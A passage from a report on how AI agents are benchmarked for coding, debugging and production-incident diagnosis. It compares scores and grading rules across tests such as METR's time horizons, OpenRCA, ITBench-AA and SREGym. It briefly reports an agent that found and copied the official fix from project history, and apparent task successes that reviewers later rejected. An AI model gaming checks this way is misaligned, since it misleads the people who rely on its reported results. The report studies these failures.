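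Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the earlier tasks with 74 harder ones in seven domains, and the best agents at its release passed about 34%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that the current version, 4.0, removed eight of those tasks and revised 20, so scores from the two versions aren't exactly comparable.

One model's results show how far apart these tests are:

| Test | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
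| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, in Claude Code | 83.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, in Claude Code | 33.8% |

The two Terminal-Bench rows use the same model in the same harness, but their scores differ by 50 points. Measuring how fast agents are improving therefore requires a scale that carries over from one set of tasks to the next.

### METR's time horizon

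METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do.

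*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore grew 180-fold in about 35 months, doubling roughly every 140 days. METR's own fits, which use many more models, show slightly faster growth. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that follows METR's data, gave 129 days in October, with a 95% range of 104 to 158.

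The horizons are much less certain than the pace. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the agent solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. People had been timed completing only five of METR's 31 longest tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are barely harder for AI. Extending the horizon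 from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it more impressive that the pace has held up since the early doublings.

METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, with a doubling about every four months in the original plot. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

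### Why 50% is a weak standard for incidents

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph built on 50% success does not address reliability. The objection matters a great deal for incident work, and METR's method makes it possible to see roughly how much. The fitted curve has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success but only 70 minutes for 80%. Those two points give a β of about 0.6, from which the rest of the curve follows:

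| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 74% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The last row is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Snowflake gives two hours as the length of a complex incident investigation. The table shows that an agent with a 12-hour horizon would still fail about a quarter of the time on work that long, even if incidents were as tidy as METR's tasks.

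An agent's usefulness also depends on whether anyone can tell which of its attempts failed. A programmer with a good test can run an agent three times and keep whichever fix passes. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, ran an agent based on the open model GPT-OSS-120B three times on each Verified problem. It solved 56.7% on an average run, 68.8% at least once and 44.8% all three times. An on-call engineer who has three conflicting diagnoses and no test to choose between them can't count on the 68.8% success rate.

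More attempts don't always help. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The result varied between attempts only on the rest.

METR calculates human times mainly from successful attempts, although people also fail at some tasks. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raised agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR's testers resemble new hires who have never seen the code, so an agent that matches them could still be well behind an on-call engineer who knows the system.

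### Tests of debugging itself

Fixing a bug doesn't show how well an agent understood it, because the agent can stumble on a change that passes the tests. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, therefore asked agents only to find the faulty line. They planted one fault, such as a wrong variable or a number off by one, in each of 610 copies of short Python programs that solve programming puzzles. To make memorized answers less useful, they also rewrote the programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops.

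The agents ran on OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and on Qwen 3.8, a much smaller model whose weights anyone can download. Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it could read only the code and the problem description. In the second, it also had tools to run the program and to use a debugger, which pauses a program so that the user can inspect its variables one step at a time. In the third, it had the same tools and an instruction to use them.

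By reading alone, the agents found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults in the original programs and 96.7% to 99.9% in the rewritten ones. Telling them to use the tools raised Luna 6's score on the rewritten programs by 2.1 percentage points and Qwen 3.8's by 1.3, but they used at least 14 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Sol 6.1 had almost no room to improve because it already found nearly all the faults by reading.

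Earlier models did much worse. Daxerer and colleagues cite a study in which models missed 78% of the faults they had found before similar rewriting. They also cite early tests in which models correctly predicted the output of tiny functions only 46% to 81% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% for recent models.

The remaining mistakes resemble those agents make when investigating incidents. One rewrite turned ordinary conditions into double negatives, which look strange but work correctly. When Luna 6 missed a fault that it had found in the original version, it picked one of these conditions instead about 71% of the time, although they made up less than 8% of the lines. Stratus made a similar mistake when it identified the shop's odd but harmless memory limit as the cause.

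But the programs were very short. Even among the hardest originals, half had fewer than 20 lines, and every program came with a precise description of what it should do. Magnuson and colleagues tested debugging in full-size projects, using all 500 Verified problems. They compared an agent that could run any command in a shell, the usual command-line interface, with one that had a debugger and limited means of running code, but no shell. The two setups were otherwise as similar as possible.

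| Model | Shell | Debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% |

In any single pair of runs, the debugger agent solved some problems that the shell agent missed, but this was mostly luck, since two attempts with the shell solved more problems than one attempt with each tool. Both models are weaker than the best available, and they may have had more practice with shells than with debuggers in training. Magnuson and colleagues also warn that the Verified set may contain too few failures that depend on a program's changing state, where a debugger should help most. Many production failures depend on changing state.

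### Which skills carry over to incidents

Reading code is the bug-fixing skill that most clearly carries over to diagnosing incidents. Once an investigation has narrowed an incident to one program whose correct behavior is known, an agent has a good chance of finding the faulty line. Familiarity with the command line also helps, and may partly explain Claude Code's lead over Stratus on *SREGym*.

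The same familiarity could also hold agents back. When the debugger was optional, the agents tested by Daxerer and colleagues used it in at most 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. Two of the three nearly always ran the program with inputs they chose instead. That worked well because a puzzle program behaves the same way each time and nobody is using it. But an engineer investigating last night's outage depends on recorded metrics and traces, which Claude Code and Codex seldom consulted in *SREGym*.

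The best evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that the company's own agents raised their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The 79% is encouraging because monitoring is part of on-call work, but noticing that a training run has gone wrong is easier than explaining why.

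Those results are also well below what METR's scale suggests. By the curve above, Claude Opus 4.6 should complete about 70% of three-hour tasks, but eight months later OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of tasks of similar length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, METR-style horizon estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon. Naam derives those estimates from a broader index of model ability, so the exact ratio is doubtful. We should still expect a gap in that direction, because METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

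Automatic checks can also reward the wrong behavior. In an early run by Magnuson and colleagues, an agent searched the project's history, found the official fix and copied it. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours. In an incident, an agent could similarly clear the alert while customers still can't use the service.

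Caution is another skill that these tests hardly measure. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account, very few of its tasks punish mistakes. On SWE-bench, too, an agent can make a bad edit, undo it and try again without doing any harm. This can lead an agent to edit without investigating. Magnuson and colleagues' debugger agent kept changing files without ever inspecting the running program, and they reduced the problem by locking the editing tool until the agent had used the debugger at least once. A harness could similarly require an agent to inspect a live system before changing it, but Stratus would have met that requirement and still changed the wrong configuration.

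## How fast have agents improved at diagnosing incidents?

Test scores for diagnosing incidents go back less than two years, a much shorter record than for fixing bugs. Progress has been fast on two of the three tests that allow comparison over time. On OpenRCA, the oldest, scores rose from 11% in January 2025 to 46% in August 2026. On SREGym-Lite, a small set of live failures, they rose from 45% to 100% between models released within about four months of each other. Scores rose more slowly on ITBench-AA, which penalizes wrong extra answers, from 47% to 56% in six months.

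### OpenRCA: finding the cause in recorded data

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online marketplace, with over 68 GB of telemetry. The records come from a series of public competitions. The researchers initially selected 412 failures, then removed 77 after three engineers checked by hand whether the telemetry pointed to the recorded cause.

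For each failure, the agent gets the telemetry and a question that names the system, a 30-minute window and the number of failures in that window. The question asks for one or more of three things: the component where the failure began, the time it began, and the reason, such as an overloaded processor. The agent picks components and reasons from a list of all the possibilities. It scores one point if every part of its answer is right and zero otherwise. A time counts as right if it is within a minute of the true time.

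The telemetry has 523 million lines, far more than a model can read. Xu and colleagues therefore built RCA-agent, a harness in which one model decides what to examine next and another writes and runs the Python code that extracts it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RCA-agent solved 38 of the 335 cases (11.34%). It correctly answered 17% of the questions that asked for one item, 9% of those that asked for two, and none that asked for all three.

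In one of the bank's failures, the agent had to identify only the component responsible. It looked for unusually high metrics, ignored brief spikes, and narrowed the candidates to three. It then followed the calls between programs and correctly chose one named Tomcat01. It also concluded that Tomcat01 was losing network packets, whereas the recorded reason was network latency. The answer still earned full marks because the reason wasn't part of the question.

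About a year later, Anthropic ran the test on its own models, using the test authors' harness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 34.9%, or 117 of the 335 failures, as an average of three runs. It also gives scores for two earlier models, which are interesting to set beside their scores for fixing bugs:

| Model | OpenRCA | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
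|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 77.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.9% | 80.9% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 80.8% | 65.4% |

Sonnet 4.5 fixed 77% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified but scored barely higher on OpenRCA than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. OpenRCA scores then nearly tripled while SWE-bench Verified scores hardly moved, partly because that benchmark was close to saturation. Even so, a model's bug-fixing score was evidently a poor guide to how well it would diagnose incidents.

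Anthropic calls OpenRCA a "simplified proxy" because it does not heavily test reasoning about long chains of dependent services.

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, August 2026) reports the latest scores. Running in Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 44.9% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 46.1%. Huang and colleagues may have averaged their results differently from Anthropic, so small differences between the two sets of figures mean little.

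### ITBench-AA: naming every cause and nothing else

Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a group of machines and restarts them when they crash. ITBench-AA consists of 59 tasks, each a snapshot of a Kubernetes system taken during a failure. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis developed it with IBM from ITBench, an earlier and broader IBM test, and kept 19 tasks unpublished.

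Each snapshot contains alerts, logs, metrics, traces, a record of system events and a map of how the services connect. The agent searches these files with shell commands and submits a list of the components it identifies as the cause of the failure. In one public task, customers cannot use a shop's front end. The alerts show when the trouble began, and the traces and logs narrow it to traffic reaching the front end. The configuration files contain a network rule that blocks all of the front end's ports, and the correct answer is the name of that rule.

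The scoring rule, as Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) sets it out, has two steps. An agent that misses any of the true causes scores zero. If it names them all, its score is the number of true causes divided by the number of components it submitted. Suppose a failure has two causes, a blocked port and an exhausted memory quota:

| Components the agent submits | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked port, memory quota | 2 ÷ 2 = 100% |
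| Blocked port, memory quota, cart service | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Blocked port, memory quota, cart service, database | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| Blocked port | 0% |

The final score is the average over all 59 tasks, with three attempts at each, so very different agents can score 50%. One might give a perfect answer half the time and miss a cause the other half. Another might find the cause of every single-cause failure but always add one component that wasn't at fault. An on-call engineer would probably prefer the second agent, since checking two components is usually quicker than starting again.

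This rule can also lower an agent's score for investigating too much. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds the right cause but also names the software that the testers used to inject the fault, which counts as a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%.

When Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol was first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra, though newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, was not in the top three, so it scored at most 52.5%. It used the fewest turns of any model, 12.9 on average. Perhaps it sometimes stopped before finding every cause, which would result in a score of zero.

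### SREGym: repairing a live system

SREGym, which includes the shop with the missing cart setting, uses running applications, so an agent can try a fix and see whether it helps, which isn't possible with a recording. The agent has half an hour to diagnose the failure and repair it.

An earlier live test, AIOpsLab, scored detecting a failure, locating it, finding its root cause and mitigating it as four separate tasks. Clark and colleagues wanted a single run from start to finish, because what an agent learns early affects what it does later. They also considered the problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench too simple. They reused 34 of them and added 43 similar ones, plus 13 of kinds that neither test had, such as hardware faults and failures with several interacting causes.

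The checklist for grading a diagnosis has nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what exactly is wrong, and how far the effects reach. The pass mark is seven-ninths, so an agent that gets one of these three aspects completely wrong fails. A program checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy. End-to-end success requires the agent to pass on both diagnosis and repair in the same run.

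In the May 2026 paper, diagnosis success rates ranged from 38.9% to 72.6%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest diagnosis rate and also the highest end-to-end rate, 60.7%. It took about five minutes on average to reach a diagnosis.

Those two rates are for runs without noise. In other runs, Clark and colleagues added two short disturbances every five minutes, such as an unrelated program restarting or a few lost network packets. Diagnosis success fell by about ten points for Claude Code, Codex, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. It fell by only two points for Stratus with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, which had a lower success rate to begin with.

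The 13 new kinds of problem were much harder. Without noise, Claude Code's end-to-end rate was 60.8% on the reused problems and 28.2% on the new ones, and Codex's fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. These rates are rough, since Claude Code's rate on the new problems was higher with noise (48.7%), which is more likely due to chance than to the noise helping. In one new problem, where a disk intermittently fails to read data, Stratus and Claude Code attributed the failure to the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

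### SREGym-Lite: from 45% to 100%

SREGym-Lite is a smaller set of 17 faults with a public leaderboard. In October, Cognition reported that its new product, Devin Oncall, had diagnosed and repaired all 17. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the best published end-to-end score for each of seven models that became available to Cognition's customers between about July and October. The scores range from 45.1%, for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, to 100%, for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in Devin Oncall.

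Cognition tested Devin Oncall itself and was advertising the product, so it had an incentive to report a good score. But another agent, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra on the public leaderboard, so Devin Oncall's score is unlikely to be only an artifact of Cognition's testing.

The Lite set does not seem to be easier than the full one, at least for Claude Code, which scored 60.7% on the full set with Sonnet 4.6 but 45.1% on the Lite set with the newer Sonnet 5. The conditions may have differed, and the Lite set has only 17 faults, so each one is worth almost six points. Still, the rise to 100% does not look like the result of trivial problems.

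### The scores over time

The table uses publication dates. The SREGym and SREGym-Lite scores measure end-to-end success, so they are lower than scores for diagnosis alone would be.

| Test | Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RCA-agent | 11.3% |
| OpenRCA | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Test authors' harness | 34.9% |
| OpenRCA | August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Codex | 44.9% |
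| OpenRCA | August 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Codex | 46.1% |
| ITBench-AA | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Stirrup | 47% |
| ITBench-AA | November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Stirrup | 56.2% |
| SREGym | May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 60.7% |
| SREGym-Lite | October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| SREGym-Lite | October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| SREGym-Lite | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
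| SREGym-Lite | October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| SREGym-Lite | October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| SREGym-Lite | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall, CloudThinker | 100% |
| SREGym-Lite | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

Newer systems generally do better within each test, but the ranking of models can change from one test to another. GPT-6 Astra scores far above GPT-5.6 Sol on SREGym-Lite but below it on ITBench-AA. Some of Astra's lead on SREGym-Lite may be due to the different harnesses used there. ITBench-AA uses the same harness, Stirrup, for every model, so the nine-point rise in its best score must come from better models.

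### Better models or better harnesses?

Huang and colleagues ran four 2026 models on OpenRCA in both RCA-agent, the harness from the original paper, and a general coding agent, which separates the contributions of models and harnesses fairly well.

| Model | RCA-agent | General coding agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.8% | 44.9% (Codex) | +13.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 46.1% (Codex) | +9.3 |
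| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 25.9% (Claude Code) | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 28.0% | 20.2% (Codex) | −7.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11.3% on OpenRCA in January 2025, using the RCA-agent harness. In the same harness, the four newer models scored 15 to 25 points higher, or 19 on average. Replacing the harness changed the scores by −8 to +13 points, or 3.5 on average. Most of the progress therefore came from better models, although the best scores needed both a newer model and a different harness.

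SREGym allows a similar comparison on a smaller scale. In Clark and colleagues' runs without noise, replacing Kimi K2.5 with Sonnet 4.6 inside Stratus raised the end-to-end rate from 32.9% to 54.8%. Moving Sonnet 4.6 from Stratus to Claude Code added another six points. On SREGym-Lite, CloudThinker went from 76.5% with Claude Opus 5 to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. The change of model may not account for all of that gain, because CloudThinker's makers may well have improved the agent in the meantime.

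The harness also matters. In the original OpenRCA tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.9% when given a sample of the telemetry in its prompt. RCA-agent, a harness that lets the model write its own code, nearly tripled that score. The same change lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 6.3% to 2.7%. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini rarely used error messages to correct code that had failed. Such a harness helps only if the model can recover from its mistakes, and more recent models are much better at this.

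#### Why hand-built procedures fell behind

Developers of earlier diagnosis agents often built the investigation procedure into the harness, using fixed steps, separate roles for several models, or a final vote. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such procedures still help. They pooled 90 cases from eight public collections, including OpenRCA and ITBench, and left out candidates with contradictory labels or no visible evidence of the fault. The agent only has to name the faulty component, so scores are higher than on OpenRCA.

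With GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, Codex named the right component first in 68.9% of cases, while the best of five published diagnosis agents did so in 54.4%. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figures were 85.6% and 63.3%. A single call to the model, with a prepared summary of the evidence and no tools, also beat all five published agents on average.

In one case that helps explain the result, a configuration fault in a demonstration shop disconnected the inventory service from the programs that do its work. The cart service could no longer reach inventory, and customers got errors. Inventory reported no errors because no requests were arriving. The best clue was in the cart's logs, where the number of lines recording a refused connection to inventory rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it.

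An agent that could write its own database queries saw that the cart was failing and searched the logs for errors. It found the refused connections, then confirmed that requests to inventory had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to none. Codex compared every metric and log from before the fault with those from during it and reached the same answer in seven commands.

Flow-of-Action, a published agent, matched the incident to a generic written procedure that has no step for reading logs, so it identified the cart as the cause. Another agent, mABC, followed the chain of calls from the alert and also stopped at the cart, because inventory had no failing calls. Two statistical methods missed the fault because they look for metrics that rise, and inventory's most informative metric had fallen.

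Bi and colleagues point out that they did not remove the fixed steps from any one agent and retest it, so they have not proved that the steps caused the lower scores. Other differences between the agents may have contributed.

Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, gave GPT-5.2 the same extracted evidence from OpenRCA with and without a five-step procedure, which included grouping the anomalies by time and preferring the earliest. On 78 marketplace failures, the model solved 11 with the procedure and 22 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

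Rachleff and colleagues describe a similar experience at Cognition. Makers of AI SREs used to compensate for weak models with very long prompts, special data collectors and custom-trained models. As models improved, developers removed instructions that had begun to hinder them. Cognition sells a general coding agent, so the conclusion that better models need less specialized support suits its business. Its own harness is also more complex than the argument might suggest, because while one agent works, a second checks its reasoning for mistakes such as treating a coincidence as a cause.

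#### Stronger models are more consistent

A simple harness leaves most decisions to the model, so its results depend heavily on which model it runs. When Bi and colleagues replaced GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy rose by 18 points in Codex and 14 in the agent that queries a database. Sol also made fewer calls and looked at fewer components. Letting the same model reason for longer made the agents examine more components and take 1.5 to 4 times as long, but raised accuracy by only two to four points.

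Most of the gain from Luna to Sol was in consistency. The researchers ran each agent three times on every case. With Luna, the agents solved between 32% and 36% of the cases in some runs but missed them in others. With Sol, this share was 7% to 8%. The share of cases solved at least once rose by two to seven percentage points, so Luna could already find most of the causes that Sol found, but not reliably.

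Scores on this test seem to level off near 87%. With Codex, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.6%, GPT-6 Astra 86.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol 87.0%, although the three models differ in general ability. Either the remaining cases are very hard or some of their labels are wrong.

#### What a harness can still add

A harness can also supply knowledge of the system under investigation, which even a strong model lacks. Huang and colleagues describe a telecom failure in which a general agent found the right time but blamed a network-error counter that had jumped more than anything else, although that counter is always erratic when the system is busy. The real cause was a container, an isolated unit in which a program runs, that had run out of processor capacity. Its processor use had risen less, but from a level that was normally close to zero. An engineer who knew the system would have recognized the cause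 immediately.

Several groups have tried to give agents such knowledge:

- RCAFlow, an agent that Gopal and Krishnan discuss, used DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024. Its reported results amount to 130 of OpenRCA's 335 cases, or 38.8%. Without its rules and written procedures, it solved 40, or 11.9%.
- Gopal and Krishnan derived rules from failures in one copy of the online marketplace and tested them on the other copy. With GPT-5.2 and the five-step procedure, the rules raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 28 out of 78. Rules written by hand raised it to 19.
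- Huang and colleagues built OpsHarness, which runs on top of a general agent. It compares successful and failed investigations, proposes additions to its notes, and keeps those that pass two checks. Averaged over four models and two tests, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 59.0%.

These gains are as large as those from a year of better models. RCAFlow stands out because it used a model about as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and still scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 did in the test's own harness. But this knowledge came from the tested systems or close copies of them, where the same few kinds of fault recur. OpenRCA has only 28 different failure reasons.

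The methods that learn from past incidents also need to know the correct diagnosis for each one. Researchers have the correct diagnoses in a test, but an agent in a company would have to learn from postmortems, and Dogga and colleagues found that the root-cause tags in postmortems are often wrong.

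## Why do incident benchmarks give such different scores?

In 2026, the best agents scored 100% on some incident tests, while on another the best model found every cause in only a quarter of the cases. Differences between models explain only part of this, because the same model can look excellent or mediocre depending on the task. For example, on *RCA Bench*, from the monitoring company Edge Delta, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon have perfect scores and 24 of the 34 models score above 0.9, so the test is saturated. But the best score is 0.726 on Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench*, which requires the model to reconstruct how a failure spread, including which component affected which.

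| Model | RCA Bench | Blast Radius Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.000 | 0.726 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.000 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.991 | 0.643 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.917 | 0.672 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.739 | 0.626 |

Kimi K3 ties for third place on the first test but comes 23rd on the second, behind GPT-5.4 mini.

### Vague reports and distant causes

The lowest scores come from *ORCA-Bench*, which gives agents very little to start with. Gong, Choi and colleagues built its 1,079 tasks from more than 50 GB of telemetry, which they recorded while running an online shop made of 19 small services for six days. The agent can read the shop's source code and query its metrics, logs and traces with the tools engineers use. The tasks vary in how precise the first report is, how many hours pass before anyone notices the failure, and whether several faults overlap. Some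 tasks contain no fault, to test whether the agent will say so.

At medium difficulty, the best of five models named every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. When the incident report was as vague as "users are reporting site issues", the best score was 10%. An agent knows where to begin if it is told that payments are failing, but a vague report leaves all 19 services as candidates. The agents often settled on the most visible symptom, and the weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of investigations.

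Removing the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. Even a 9-point loss would be more than a third of the best score. OpenRCA provides only telemetry, so agents there never have source code to work with.

The low scores need some caution because Gong and colleagues include researchers at Traversal, which sells an AI SRE and argues that frontier models alone are not enough for this work. The 25.3% score may also already be out of date. The published summary calls the five models "frontier" without naming them, and SREGym-Lite scores rose from 45% to 100% between models released about four months apart.

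Gong and colleagues also argue that agents would do even worse in real companies, because the test uses a public codebase, presents one incident at a time, and gives agents no prior knowledge of the system. The first two conditions make the test easier than real work, but the lack of prior knowledge makes it harder, because a company can give its agent notes on past incidents. So it is unclear whether the test overstates or understates what agents could do in production.

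Causes are also harder to find when they are further from the symptom, at least for some models. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 runs on RCABench, a test built on a train-booking application. An agent called ThinkDepth.ai, running on Qwen3.5-Plus, found the faulty service in 85.5% of cases when it was two steps from the alarm, but in only 57.1% when it was five steps away. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same agent scored 88.2% and 85.7%. The percentages suggest that only about 21 cases had five steps, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

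### What counts as a correct answer

Some benchmarks require an agent to name only the faulty component, while others also require the type of fault. *Cloud-OpsBench* requires both and makes it possible to see how much the second requirement affects scores. It contains 754 failures of 57 types, produced in two demonstration applications, OnlineBoutique (11 services) and TrainTicket (41). Every agent receives the same recorded responses from twelve diagnostic tools, captured during each failure.

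GLM-5.1 had the best joint score on OnlineBoutique, at 78%, and GPT-5 had the best on TrainTicket, at 68%. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases but got both parts right in only 68%. The same answers would have scored 18 points higher if only the component had been graded.

The mix of easy and hard faults has an even larger effect:

| Model and application | Easy | Medium | Hard |
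|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 87% | 67% | 45% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 88% | 89% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1, OnlineBoutique | 91% | 73% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1, TrainTicket | 73% | 56% | 0% |

An easy fault usually leaves a direct clue, such as a message that a program could not start. The hard faults in TrainTicket slow down parts of the system while every program still looks healthy. Just over half of the 754 cases are easy. With a different mix of easy and hard cases, GPT-5's score on TrainTicket could have been anywhere from 0% to almost 90%. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may handle the hard cases better.

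Strict grading lowers scores further. In *CTBench* (2026), a test on telecom networks, the agent's list of causes must match the answer key exactly. Codex with GPT-5.5 failed 66 of 126 tasks, often after running the right commands and seeing useful evidence. Some answers left out one of several independent causes, and others added an unnecessary one or broke the required format. A format error would matter little to an engineer, but a missing cause could leave the service broken.

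### Right answers without proof

An agent can also score well without having done enough to justify its answer. Cloud-OpsBench measures this with a list of facts that together prove each diagnosis. In one case, a service that converts currencies received no traffic. Kubernetes decides which programs receive a service's traffic by matching labels. This service was looking for programs with two particular labels, and its programs had only one of them. The researchers defined four facts:

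- M1: no programs are attached to the service.
- M2: the service requires both labels.
- M3: the programs lack one of them.
- M4: the configuration file shows both the required labels and the actual ones.

The proof is complete if the agent establishes M1 and either M4, using the configuration file, or both M2 and M3, using two separate checks. An agent that establishes only M1 and M2 gets full credit for the first part and half for the second, so it scores 75% overall even though its proof is incomplete.

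GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without a complete proof in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. These cases made up nearly half of its correct answers. The researchers read 100 investigations by three models that had been marked correct but unproven. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22, it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. The other five had a valid proof that the researchers had not anticipated.

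In one of these investigations, an agent correctly blamed slow responses on a delay in the code without ever opening the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. The agent had seen the slowest responses rise from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and it had a list of the possible fault types, so it could pick the most likely one. An engineer has no such list in a real incident and would still have to find the instruction that caused the delay.

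Experienced engineers also take shortcuts, and a familiar error message can justify a quick restart. This becomes a problem when several faults produce the same message. Even complete evidence does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. Qwen3-14B collected all of the evidence and still got the diagnosis wrong in about a fifth of cases.

The harness can make investigations more thorough. On TrainTicket, GLM-5.1 completed the proof in 38% of cases in a simple loop and 81% in Codex, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

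OpenRCA's successor, OpenRCA 2.0, adds labels for the causal path. Lu and colleagues report its main result as 76.0% for identifying a correct root-cause service, but only 61.5% for following a verified path from cause to symptom. In their own runs, which showed a similar gap, switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen3.5-Plus to Sonnet 4.6 raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%. But in the cases where it found the right service, its score for reconstructing the links between services, which penalizes both missing and invented links, barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.67 out of 1. Finding the cause and explaining the failure seem to improve at different rates, which fits the gap between Edge Delta's two tests.

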